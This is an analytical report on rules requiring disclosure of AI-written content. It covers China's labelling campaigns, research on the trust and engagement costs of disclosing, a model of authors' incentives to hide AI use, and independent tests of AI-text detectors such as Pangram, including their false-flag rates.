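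The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has responded with repeated campaigns. In February 2026 it announced that it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, by OCPL's figures, so the removals equal about 0.4% of one day's uploads. In April the regulator penalised the AI tools CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for failing to label their output properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

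Under this pressure, six Chinese platforms labelled more than 600,000 videos, removed 37,000 and suspended 3,400 accounts in about a month, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). Those totals include staged marketing and fictional scenes as well as AI content. The platforms added the labels after publication, so some viewers had presumably already watched the videos without them.

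China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) describes a May order from the regulator that makes uploaders choose a label before they can publish a short video. The options include "AI-generated content" and, for people who filmed real events, "no label required". This should help with users who forget or don't know the rule. A user who wants to deceive can still pick the wrong option, but she then has to make a false statement instead of just leaving the label off. A text platform could add the same step without new technology.

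Rednote has gone further than the law requires. In February it said it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Xiaohongshu is the app's Chinese name). From January to April it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, OCPL reports. Over 800,000 of these were AI-run accounts, and nearly 150,000 were AI-generated fake posts. Rednote receives more than nine million posts a day, so the fake posts it caught amount to roughly one in 7,000. Such posts may be rare, or Rednote may miss most of them, and the published figures don't show which.

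According to OCPL, Rednote is strict because automated accounts threaten the human contact that attracts its users. Platforms that earn money from sheer traffic have less reason to act, and ChinaTalk adds that none of them wants to be stricter than its competitors. Stricter detection also risks wrongly flagging more human creators, as already happens to some on Chinese platforms.

The regulator's growing removal totals are a poor guide to compliance. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that a campaign from April to June 2025, before the Measures took effect, removed more than 960,000 items. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) puts the total for the latest campaign at 5.61 million by September 2026. Both campaigns covered AI misuse in general, including impersonation, so the increase may reflect a broader search,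 more AI content or worse behaviour.

China's national standard specifies what a label should look like. The text on an image, for example, must measure at least 5% of the shortest side. But OCPL notes that the rules set no minimum for how much unlabelled AI content a platform has to catch. A platform's labels can therefore meet the standard even if it misses most of the posts that need them. OCPL concludes that the regulator is really trying to keep violations within a tolerable range, and uses repeated campaigns to remind everyone that it is watching.

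### The missing figure for text

On the EA Forum, on the big video platforms and in China, asking authors to disclose AI use was not enough, and the people in charge added software to detect it. No platform appears to have published the share of AI-written posts whose authors disclose it, which would be the most useful figure for written posts. The nearest figures differ widely. About one in 40 research papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it, while creators disclosed it on about 42% of the posts from TikTok's AI-focused accounts. A small forum with attentive moderators might do better than either. The rate is probably lower than TikTok's on a large site where people use pseudonyms and nobody checks, because most of those TikTok accounts posted only AI videos and had little reason to hide it. Most AI-written posts would therefore probably go undisclosed under a rule that relies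 only on authors, but this is an inference from other kinds of content.

Some organisations could measure how much AI-made content is labelled. LessWrong scans posts for AI text and requires authors to mark it, so its moderators could count how many high-scoring posts contain a marked block. The EA Forum could do the same for the months when it still required statements. Detector errors would affect both counts. Anthropic and Google could avoid that problem by searching a public forum for their own watermarks and checking how many of the watermarked posts disclose AI use. Their count would cover only longer posts from their own models and would have to leave out translations.

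## What disclosing costs the author, and the incentive to hide

An author who says that a model wrote her post may lose readers, money or trust. The risk of these losses could explain much of the low compliance with disclosure rules, because an author who understands a rule may still break it to avoid them. Researchers have measured the losses in crowdfunding, in professional work and on video apps, but rarely for ordinary written posts.

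The measured penalty for disclosing AI use depends on which posts are compared. If readers prefer human work, a labelled AI post will do worse than a human one, but that is a penalty for using AI. Disclosure itself carries a penalty only if the labelled post also does worse than the same AI post would have done without a label. Several of the best-known studies can't separate these two penalties.

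### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

The largest estimate comes from Kickstarter, a site where people pledge money to creative projects still in development. On 29 August 2023, it began requiring creators to say whether and how they had used AI, and it shows their answers on the project page. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) examined 35,832 projects that closed in the year before or after the rule began.

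Pledges rise and fall for many reasons, so comparing only AI projects before and after the rule would be misleading. Wang and Liang used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change for AI projects with the change for other projects over the same period. For example, if pledges to AI projects had halved while pledges to other projects fell by a sixth, the estimated effect of the rule would be a 40% fall. This method works only if pledges to both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the rule, as they did in the year before it.

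The real result was close to that example. Relative to other projects, AI projects raised 39.8% less money after the rule and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. Their chance of reaching the funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points, and Kickstarter pays creators nothing if they miss the goal.

Nobody had to declare AI use before the rule, so Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for 132 terms such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". They found about 5,300 over the two years, but only 1,220 projects disclosed AI use once the rule required it. If the AI projects were spread evenly over time, about 3,000 of them closed after the rule, and roughly six in ten of those carried no disclosure. The 39.8% is therefore an average that includes many projects whose backers never saw a notice. Either the notice hurt the projects that carried it by much more than this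 average, or something else was also reducing pledges to projects that mentioned AI.

The obvious alternative explanation is a change in attitudes. Backers may have grown tired of AI projects in late 2023 and 2024, or creators may have launched more weak ones. Comparing AI projects with other projects can't remove the effect of a change that is specific to AI projects, and similar trends before August 2023 don't rule out such a change afterwards.

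Wang and Liang also checked their result using actual disclosures. They matched projects that disclosed AI use with similar projects from before the rule, and did the same for projects that disclosed nothing. The estimated losses were even larger, at about 63% of funds and 47% of backers. But the earlier projects had not necessarily used AI, so some of the loss may have come from backers disliking the generated artwork itself. The rule probably did cost creators money, but 39.8% is a poor estimate of the loss caused by the label alone.

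### Wording that helps and wording that hurts

After the rule took effect, projects that disclosed a limited use of AI raised about 74% less than comparable projects with no disclosure. The gap was about 88% for projects that disclosed that AI had produced most of their output. It was smaller when creators explained specifically what the AI did or wrote about it personally and candidly, and larger when they sounded very enthusiastic.

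These are correlations, so Wang and Liang followed them with four online experiments on 318 people in the United States. Each participant read about a real Kickstarter project with one of two versions of its AI statement. One was close to the original, and in the other ChatGPT had changed a single feature. Participants then rated how willing they would be to pledge, from 1 to 7.

| Feature of the AI statement | Average rating when high | Average rating when low |
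|---|---|---|
| How much of the work AI did | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| How specific the explanation was | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| How personal and sincere it sounded | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| How enthusiastic it sounded | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Participants thought creators who relied heavily on AI were less competent. Gushing statements made them suspect "AI washing" (exaggerating what a project's AI can do), and this suspicion also lowered their opinion of the creator.

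Only about 40 people saw each version, and the averages leave out 52 who didn't notice the intended difference, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The pattern held when Wang and Liang included those people. Because every participant saw some kind of disclosure, the experiments can help a creator choose how to disclose AI use, but they can't show whether she would do better not to disclose it.

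The losses may also be smaller for written posts. A Kickstarter backer pays for something the creator still has to deliver, so doubts about the creator's competence matter a great deal, while a forum reader risks only a few minutes. The advice on wording seems more likely to apply to posts, since "I dictated this and Claude fixed the grammar" should worry readers less than "made with AI".

More detail doesn't always help, though. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a study of news readers in which detailed disclosures reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants said they preferred detail. The same disclosures led readers to check sources more often, which is bad for the publisher but may be the purpose of a disclosure rule.

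### Trust in people who admit it

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that admitting AI use reduced trust every time (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less. The closest case to a written post was a cover letter, and a job applicant who admitted using AI for one was also trusted less.

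Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a person had checked the result. An author who used Claude only to correct her spelling could therefore lose trust by saying so. This is compatible with the Kickstarter findings, since good wording can reduce a loss without removing it.

LeeYouk reports that trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A platform therefore can't prevent the loss of trust just by requiring disclosure, though a mandatory rule might seem fairer because everyone who uses AI has to make the same admission.

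In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to what people expect of human work. Someone who discloses AI use seems to depart from the normal way of doing the job, then seems less committed to it, and finally less authentic. They warn that this loss can encourage people to hide AI use and penalise those who follow the rules, even if their work is just as good.

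Hiding AI use is also risky, because trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed it, for example after running a detector. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) concludes that being upfront may be the better policy, and that the threat of exposure can motivate compliance if an organisation enforces its rule strictly. That advice is sound for someone likely to be found out. But if most hidden AI use stays hidden, the average person who hides it may still be better off than one who discloses it.

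These experiments mostly concern professionals whose work other people depend on. A Substack writer with paying subscribers is in a similar position, but someone who posts under a pseudonym has less reputation to lose. In 2025, familiarity with technology made only a small difference to the penalty for disclosing. Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal, and AI writing has become much more common since 2025.

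### Likes and views

The estimated penalty for disclosing AI use is much smaller on social media than on Kickstarter. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the app made disclosure mandatory. The analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts (Science Says, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*). Posts with an AI disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one (Sherlock Communications, *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*).

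Carney et al. also ran eight experiments to find out why. Disclosure weakened the one-sided bond people form with a creator they follow, partly because viewers thought the creator had put in less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss. Viewers didn't seem worried about quality or hostile to AI in general. If the same is true of writing, disclosure should hurt a personal newsletter more than a guide to tax forms.

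A Copenhagen Business School study of visual posts supports that guess. In two experiments, researchers showed almost 700 people identical posts with different labels. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports that an "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points on emotional posts and 27 on informative ones. An "AI-enhanced" label lowered it by 24 and 13 points. A rule that puts both kinds of use under one label therefore penalizes authors who used AI lightly for more than they did.

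The study also tested the timing of the label, which EA Forum members had argued about. When people saw an emotional post first and learned afterward that AI had enhanced it, the loss shrank by about 13 points. The delay made no difference for fully generated posts. Moving the label to the end might therefore help authors who used AI only to enhance their posts, but it would no longer warn readers in advance.

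Participants in an experiment usually notice the label, while people scrolling through a feed may not. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, says that by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes two studies from 2025 in which labels barely changed how people engaged with posts. A label that hardly anyone notices does almost no harm to the author who discloses, but it is also of little use to readers. If a platform makes its labels prominent enough to be useful, disclosing will probably hurt authors more.

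Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, however, describes a study of short videos in which disclosure could increase engagement while making viewers think less of the video's quality. In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied a large video platform that introduced a disclosure policy, comparing categories with a lot of AI video to those with little. AI videos generally lost plays and likes after the policy began, but labelled ones drew more engagement than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label.

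Both results can be true. The policy may have made viewers warier of AI video in general, while a label may have reassured them that the creator wasn't trying to fool them. In that case the rule harms creators who use AI but rewards those who admit it. Or creators who follow rules may also make better videos, which would have done well without a label. Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan to address this kind of problem. Still, they compare labelled with unlabelled AI videos, which is closer to the choice an author faces than comparing AI with human work.

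For text, the best available clue is that AI-written posts on LinkedIn got slightly higher engagement. Most of those posts had no public label, so the finding suggests that undisclosed AI text can do well, but it doesn't show how much a label would have hurt their authors. A trial that labels posts at random would measure that, and researchers at Hunan University registered one in January 2026. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026) describes a plan to test tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" on a major knowledge-sharing platform.

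### When hiding pays

An author who has already used AI has to weigh a certain loss from disclosing against a possible, larger loss from being caught. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, turn this choice into a formal model. It uses five quantities:

- *v* is the audience the AI post would get without a label.
- *f* is the fraction of that audience's value that remains once the post has a label.
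- *β* is the chance that the platform detects undisclosed AI use.
- *k* is the fraction that remains after a further loss of trust, because readers now know that the author hid it.
- *p* is the sanction, measured in the same units as the audience.

If the author discloses, she gets *f* × *v*. If she hides her AI use, she can expect (1 − *β*) × *v* + *β* × (*f* × *k* × *v* − *p*). The first term covers the case where she isn't caught and keeps her full audience, and the second covers what remains if the platform catches her. The cost of using AI and the platform's share of the revenue are the same either way, so they don't affect her choice.

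Suppose, for illustration, that an essay written by Claude would get 1,000 reads without a label, and a label would reduce that by 20%. The author gets 800 reads if she discloses. If she hides her AI use, the platform has a 30% chance of catching her. It would then add the label, and a quarter of the remaining readers would leave because she had concealed it, which leaves 600. If the platform imposes no further penalty, hiding gives her an average of 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 600 = 880 reads, which is more than the 800 she would get by disclosing.

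A sanction changes the result if it makes her lose more than 267 reads, because a 30% chance of losing 267 reads cancels out the 80 she gains on average by hiding. The platform could impose such a sanction by showing the essay to fewer people. The next table varies the share of reads lost to the label and the chance of detection, and keeps everything else the same. The 7% loss is similar to the TikTok estimate, and the 40% loss to the Kickstarter one.

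| Readers lost to the label | Chance of detection | Reads if she discloses | Average reads if she hides, with no sanction | Sanction needed to make disclosure pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 800 | 880 | More than 267 reads |
| 7% | 30% | 930 | 909 | None |
| 40% | 30% | 600 | 835 | More than 783 reads |
| 20% | 10% | 800 | 960 | More than 1,600 reads |
| 20% | 60% | 800 | 760 | None |

When a label reduces an essay's reads only slightly, the author has good reason to be honest even if the platform never punishes anyone. When it reduces them by 40%, the threat of removing the essay isn't enough to deter her from hiding AI use, because she would have only 450 reads left to lose after being caught. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed all the reads the essay could ever get, so the platform would have to threaten her future posts as well, for example by suspending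 her account.

Real authors don't calculate this precisely, and some will disclose because they think it's right. Authors also have to guess the chance of detection. Wu and colleagues assume the platform's detector is right more than half the time, but an author who thinks it is much less accurate will act on her own estimate.

### Why the best sanction may be mild, or zero

In the model, setting the sanction high enough to stop all hiding is often a mistake, because the platform earns a share of what every post makes and wants as much engagement as possible.

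Creators in the model differ in how much an AI label would hurt them. A poet might lose most of her readers, while someone who writes software tips might lose hardly any. Under a disclosure rule with a modest penalty for hiding AI use, creators can split into three groups. Those with the most to lose, like the poet, write without AI because getting caught using it would hurt them too much. Those with little to lose, like the software writer, use AI and disclose it, and those in between use it and hide it.

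Under a heavier sanction, some authors who hide their AI use go back to writing their own posts, and others start to disclose. The platform gains at first from those who go back to writing, because they had used AI to save effort and their AI posts drew less engagement than their own writing would have. It loses from those who disclose, because the label puts off readers who would have enjoyed the post without it. The most profitable sanction for the platform balances the gain against the loss, so it deters some hiding but not all of it.

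The platform's best policy on hidden AI use changes as AI improves. In the settings Wu and colleagues use for their charts, and if AI halves the cost of making a post, their formulas imply that the platform should stop all hiding until an unlabelled AI post draws 1.3 times the engagement of a human one. Between 1.3 and about 1.9 times, it should tolerate some hiding. Above that, it does best with no sanction. Hardly anyone would write without AI at that point, so a moderate sanction would bring back no human writing and would only lead to more posts carrying a label that puts readers off.

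In the model, mandatory disclosure earns the platform more than detection alone only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate, and it always reduces creators' total earnings. Once AI posts are valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit under a disclosure rule, because it labels posts that would have done better without a label. A commercial platform may therefore have little reason to improve its detector or make its labels easy to see.

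These conclusions depend on what the platform wants. The model ignores readers' wish to know who wrote a post, except where it affects engagement. LessWrong's moderators reject many AI posts on purpose, so they would see some of the platform's losses in the model as gains and could reasonably choose a much stricter sanction. The model also assumes that people whom the detector wrongly flags can clear their names without any effort or loss, which makes heavy sanctions look better than they would be in practice.

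A platform can also take the choice away from the author by labelling every AI post itself, as the EA Forum now tries to do. In the example, the essay would then get 800 reads whether or not its author admitted using Claude. She would still do worse than if the essay had no label, but she would no longer lose out to authors who lie. How well this works depends on how many AI posts the platform's detector misses.

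## Whether detectors can enforce a rule on text

As of late 2026, the best AI-text detectors catch nearly all long posts that a model wrote from start to finish, and they very rarely flag human writing. They are much less reliable on short posts, edited posts and text from a brand-new model.

### How a detector turns a post into a label

To train the detector that the EA Forum and Substack use, Pangram starts with human writing such as essays, reviews, news and Wikipedia articles, and has language models write a close match for each sample. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique synthetic mirroring. A neural network then learns to score the AI version higher than the human one. Because both versions cover the same subject, the network can distinguish them only by their wording.

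According to Pangram, the first round of training produces a detector that is about 99% accurate, which is far too low for a site with millions of posts. The company then runs the detector on large collections of human text, adds the pieces it wrongly flags to the training data, and retrains it. After several rounds, false flags become very rare.

The finished detector splits a long post into overlapping windows and gives each one a score from 0 (no AI involvement) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Where neighbouring windows get different results, it scores smaller windows to find the boundary. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) labels scores up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher as AI. The score estimates how much AI shaped the text, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the author used AI.

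Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, the score above which text is flagged as AI-written. Raising it usually means fewer human passages are wrongly flagged but more AI passages are missed. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago audit of four detectors, Jabarian and Imas (2025) raised the threshold of one of them, Pangram, from 0.1 to 0.9. Its false flags fell from two of 1,992 human passages to none, but the share of Claude Opus 4 passages it missed rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. They recommend that an organisation decide the highest false positive rate it can accept, which they call a policy cap, then set the threshold to stay below it.

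### Why short, edited, translated and mixed posts are hard

Detectors rely on patterns across many word choices, so a short reply gives them little evidence. Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words. When Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. GPTZero, a competing detector, wrongly flagged about 3% of each and missed a tenth of the blog passages by Claude Opus 4. These figures are rough because the test used fewer than 70 human passages of each kind, but they suggest that platforms shouldn't scan one-line comments.

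Text edited by a model carries fainter stylistic traces than text it generated, and the traces are different. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 14 measurable features of style. Text that a model wrote from scratch used a wider range of words than human text and used them more evenly. When a model edited a person's text, the range grew only a little and the evenness fell. The features could distinguish edited text from generated text, but they were much worse at distinguishing edited text from human writing. Neural detectors that specialise in edited text were better at detecting a model's edits.

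There is also no agreed definition of edited text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. The detector Pangram ignores edits that light, so they left it out of that part of the test. They also tested two other specialised detectors, and asked general chatbots who had written each text. One chatbot, Claude Fable 5.2, was right about all the wholly human texts and 96.5% of the wholly AI ones, but only 81% of the texts that a model had rewritten or polished.

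A rule that permits polishing but restricts rewriting depends on these cases. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* concludes that one such rule, for scientists who review one another's papers, cannot currently be enforced.

Pangram classes translation as light assistance, along with spelling fixes. If that works as intended, the essay that its author wrote in Portuguese and translated with Claude should score between 0.25 and 0.5, and the EA Forum might leave it unlabelled. Pangram can also miss AI text in other languages. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the AI text in a set of non-English documents, although most of it came from 2023 models, whose text is easier to detect.

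Pangram can locate the boundary between human and AI text in a mixed post only to within about 75 words at best. "Mixed" verdicts are also less reliable than "AI" verdicts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two detectors on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT, which almost certainly contained no AI text. Both detectors wrongly flagged few essays when only "AI" verdicts counted, but many more when "mixed" verdicts counted too.

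### How accurate detectors are in independent tests

The Chicago audit paired its 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, with passages by four models. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages of any type, and no blog posts. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and Originality.ai, another commercial detector, up to 2.2%, both on short reviews. Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages of any type, Originality.ai 4.5% and GPTZero 7%. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds that suited the same passages. GPTZero objects that they also read the wrong field of its output, and it came first in its own rerun.

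The research group Epoch AI found in June 2026 that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The passages were about 500 words each, came from 99 well-known writers, and predated ChatGPT. When three current models wrote 297 passages from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. The AI texts included Reddit posts.

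Measuring very rare errors requires larger samples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table compares their result with the others. It covers only Pangram because the text platforms have chosen that detector.

| Test | Human texts | False flags | AI text missed |
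|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages of six types | 0% to 0.8%, depending on type | 0% to 2%, depending on type and model |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by well-known writers | None | None of 297 simply prompted passages |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays | 0.3% of applicants | Not measured |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 | 6.5% to 80%, depending on model |
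| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 29% of non-English text |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English texts | None | About 3% |

Pangram claimed about one false flag per 10,000 human texts for version 3.3. For Pangram 4, it claims one in 24,000 and says the detector catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). The last three tests in the table found three false flags among roughly 35,000 human texts, or about one in 12,000. They used different versions of the detector, and with only three errors, the true rate could be from one in 4,000 to one in 56,000. The older claim is therefore plausible, but these tests are too small to confirm the newer one. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram, but the other two studies had similar results. GPTZero claims a false-flag rate of 0.08%, or one in 1,250,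 according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

None of the three large samples consists of forum posts, and error rates vary by type of text. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports 0.01% for questions and answers on social media, while Masrour and colleagues report 0.49% for poetry. Detectors with similar test scores can also disagree about real text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram classified 108 of those as AI and GPTZero classified them as human, and nobody knows which was right.

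Detectors got their bad reputation from much weaker software. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, claimed a false positive rate below 1% in 2023, but a Washington Post test found a rate above 50%, according to Straight Arrow's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags*. The Chicago audit included an old open-source detector trained on GPT-2, a 2019 model. It flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the type of text.

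A platform can't assume that a published error rate will hold on its own pages. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram's detector to flag 1% of human benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, perhaps because standard page templates set it off. A forum that has posts from before ChatGPT can run the same check on them, but the check will understate the error rate if the detector's developers trained it on those posts.

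### New models and disguised text

The widest range in the table comes from the test most similar to the case of the forum member with her dozen bullet points. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce human abstracts to their key points and then expand those points back into abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 80% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. The company had already acknowledged when it released version 3.3 that its detector was labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

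Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors. A detector trained on text from a company's earlier models usually recognised the next model's abstracts, typically catching 95% of them. But detectors trained this way caught only 27% of GPT-5's abstracts and 4% of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the AI abstracts but wrongly flagged 12% of human-written ones. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's.

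Ordinary posts are probably easier to classify than abstracts, which are short and formal. Epoch AI also found scientific writing the hardest to classify. Pangram has since retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. But a platform that enforces a rule with a detector still needs to retest the detector after every major model release, and few platforms have the staff for that.

Authors can also disguise AI text, with mixed success. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular writer, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. On imitated blog posts, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

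In the earlier example, the author gets 800 reads if she discloses that Claude wrote her essay. If the software catches 90% of AI posts, she averages 640 by hiding it, so she gets more reads by disclosing even without any sanction. If the software catches only 20%, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer, she averages 920 by hiding it.

### How far to trust a single flag

Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong flags if there is little AI text to find. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the share of AI posts that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is then

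*b* × *c* ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and its detector catches 90% of the AI ones.

| AI share of posts | False positive rate | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 95.7% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 180,000 | 80 | 99.96% |
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 64.7% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 18,000 | 98 | 99.5% |

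In the third row, more than a third of the flagged authors wrote their own posts. The detector is as accurate as in the first row, but there are a tenth as many AI posts to catch and more human posts to flag by mistake. In its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram made this argument against a competitor, Originality.ai, whose false positive rate it put at 9.24%. If 2% of posts were AI-generated, a detector with that false positive rate would produce five wrong flags for every right one.

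Both base rates occur on real platforms. Pangram classified 41% of long LinkedIn posts as AI-generated, but 98% of Reddit replies as human. Replies are also short, which raises the false positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written replies, it produces 19,600 false flags for every 18,000 correct ones, so most of its flags are wrong. A flag on a long LinkedIn post is therefore much more reliable than one on a Reddit reply.

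The catch rate mostly affects how many unflagged posts are AI-generated. In the second row, 20% of posts are AI-generated and the false positive rate is 0.01%. If the detector catches 90% of AI posts, about one unflagged post in 40 is AI-generated. If a new model cuts the catch rate to 20%, it is about one in six. In both cases more than 99% of flagged posts are AI-generated, so moderators may not notice from disputed labels that the detector is missing more AI posts.

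### What a watermark adds

A company can calculate a watermark's false positive rate, whereas it can only estimate a detector's from samples. The unmarked 55-word paragraph in Every's example had a one in 28 chance of looking marked. A post five times as long would have 40 free word choices instead of eight, and its chance of matching the key at the same proportion of them, 35 or more, is about one in 1.4 million. The author's style doesn't affect this calculation, because anyone writing without the key can match it only by luck. People whose own prose resembles a model's are therefore much less likely to be falsely flagged by a watermark check than by a detector.

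A forum needs the AI company's help to check text for a watermark. Only whoever runs the model can add the watermark, and the company has to keep the key secret because a public key would help people remove or forge the mark. The company must therefore run the checks itself or choose whom to trust with them. A forum that wanted full coverage would need such an arrangement with every major AI company, and it would still miss text from models that people run on their own computers, where the user decides whether to add a watermark.

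A watermark match is strong evidence that a particular company's model chose the words, but the lack of a match is little evidence that a person did. Watermarks are therefore most useful in disputes. If an author insists she wrote a flagged post herself, a match would count heavily against her, unless she had only used the model to translate or tidy her own text.

### Four ways to use an imperfect score

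Moderators can use a detector's score privately, as they did on the EA Forum before it had public labels. On a forum with 100 posts a day, 20 of them AI-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would give moderators about 18 correct flags a day and fewer than one wrong one. That is tolerable if they respond to a flag only by asking the author how she wrote the post. They won't correct many errors by rereading it. When Isley and colleagues had admissions staff judge essays by eye, the staff's ratings would have ranked a random AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one only about 70% of the time. On a platform with a million posts a day and the same share of AI text, moderators would face 188,000 flags a day, so this use suits small sites.

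Reader-triggered scans, like Substack's, make flags more reliable. Readers mostly scan posts they already suspect, so AI-written posts make up a larger share of scanned posts than of the whole feed. If half the scanned posts are AI-written, a 1% false positive rate leaves 99% of flags correct. That is somewhat optimistic, because the software may also wrongly flag the human posts that readers find suspicious. Scanning on request is also cheaper than scanning every post. At Pangram's list price of five cents per 100 words, scanning a million 200-word posts a day would cost $100,000 daily, although Desai and colleagues found that a general chatbot could detect AI text for about a fourteenth of Pangram's price.

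Readers see a detector's result before anyone has checked it, and each new post is another chance of an error. If errors fell at random, a person who publishes every week would have a 41% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year at a 1% false positive rate, 5% at 0.1%, and 0.5% at 0.01%. For a scan that readers run on only some posts, a false positive rate of 0.1% seems about the most writers should have to accept.

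Public labels, such as the EA Forum's three, expose every post to the risk of being wrongly flagged as AI-written, so they need a false-positive rate closer to one in 10,000. Pangram seems to achieve this on long English posts. "~Entirely AI Written" is the most trustworthy label. "Partly AI-written" covers the mixed and edited posts on which detectors are weakest, so readers should treat it as a hint.

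Automatic removal requires the lowest error rate, because the author loses her post before anyone has looked at it. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 papers without review in 2026 after screening with Pangram, 18% of the submissions to one of its tracks. Larger sites need lower error rates. If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human posts, a forum with 20 posts a day would wrongly reject fewer than one a year, so LessWrong's automatic rejections are defensible if its detector is that good. At the same rate, a platform with a million posts a day, a fifth of them AI-written, would remove 80 human posts a day, or about 29,000 a year. Even at the one in 24,000 that Pangram now claims, it would remove about 12,000 a year. A site of that size should not delete posts based on the detector's score alone. It could hold a flagged post and ask the author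 about it first.

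## Human writers wrongly labelled as AI

A detector with a low average error rate can still be unfair if it keeps wrongly flagging the same people. In the best-known study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two were flagged by none.

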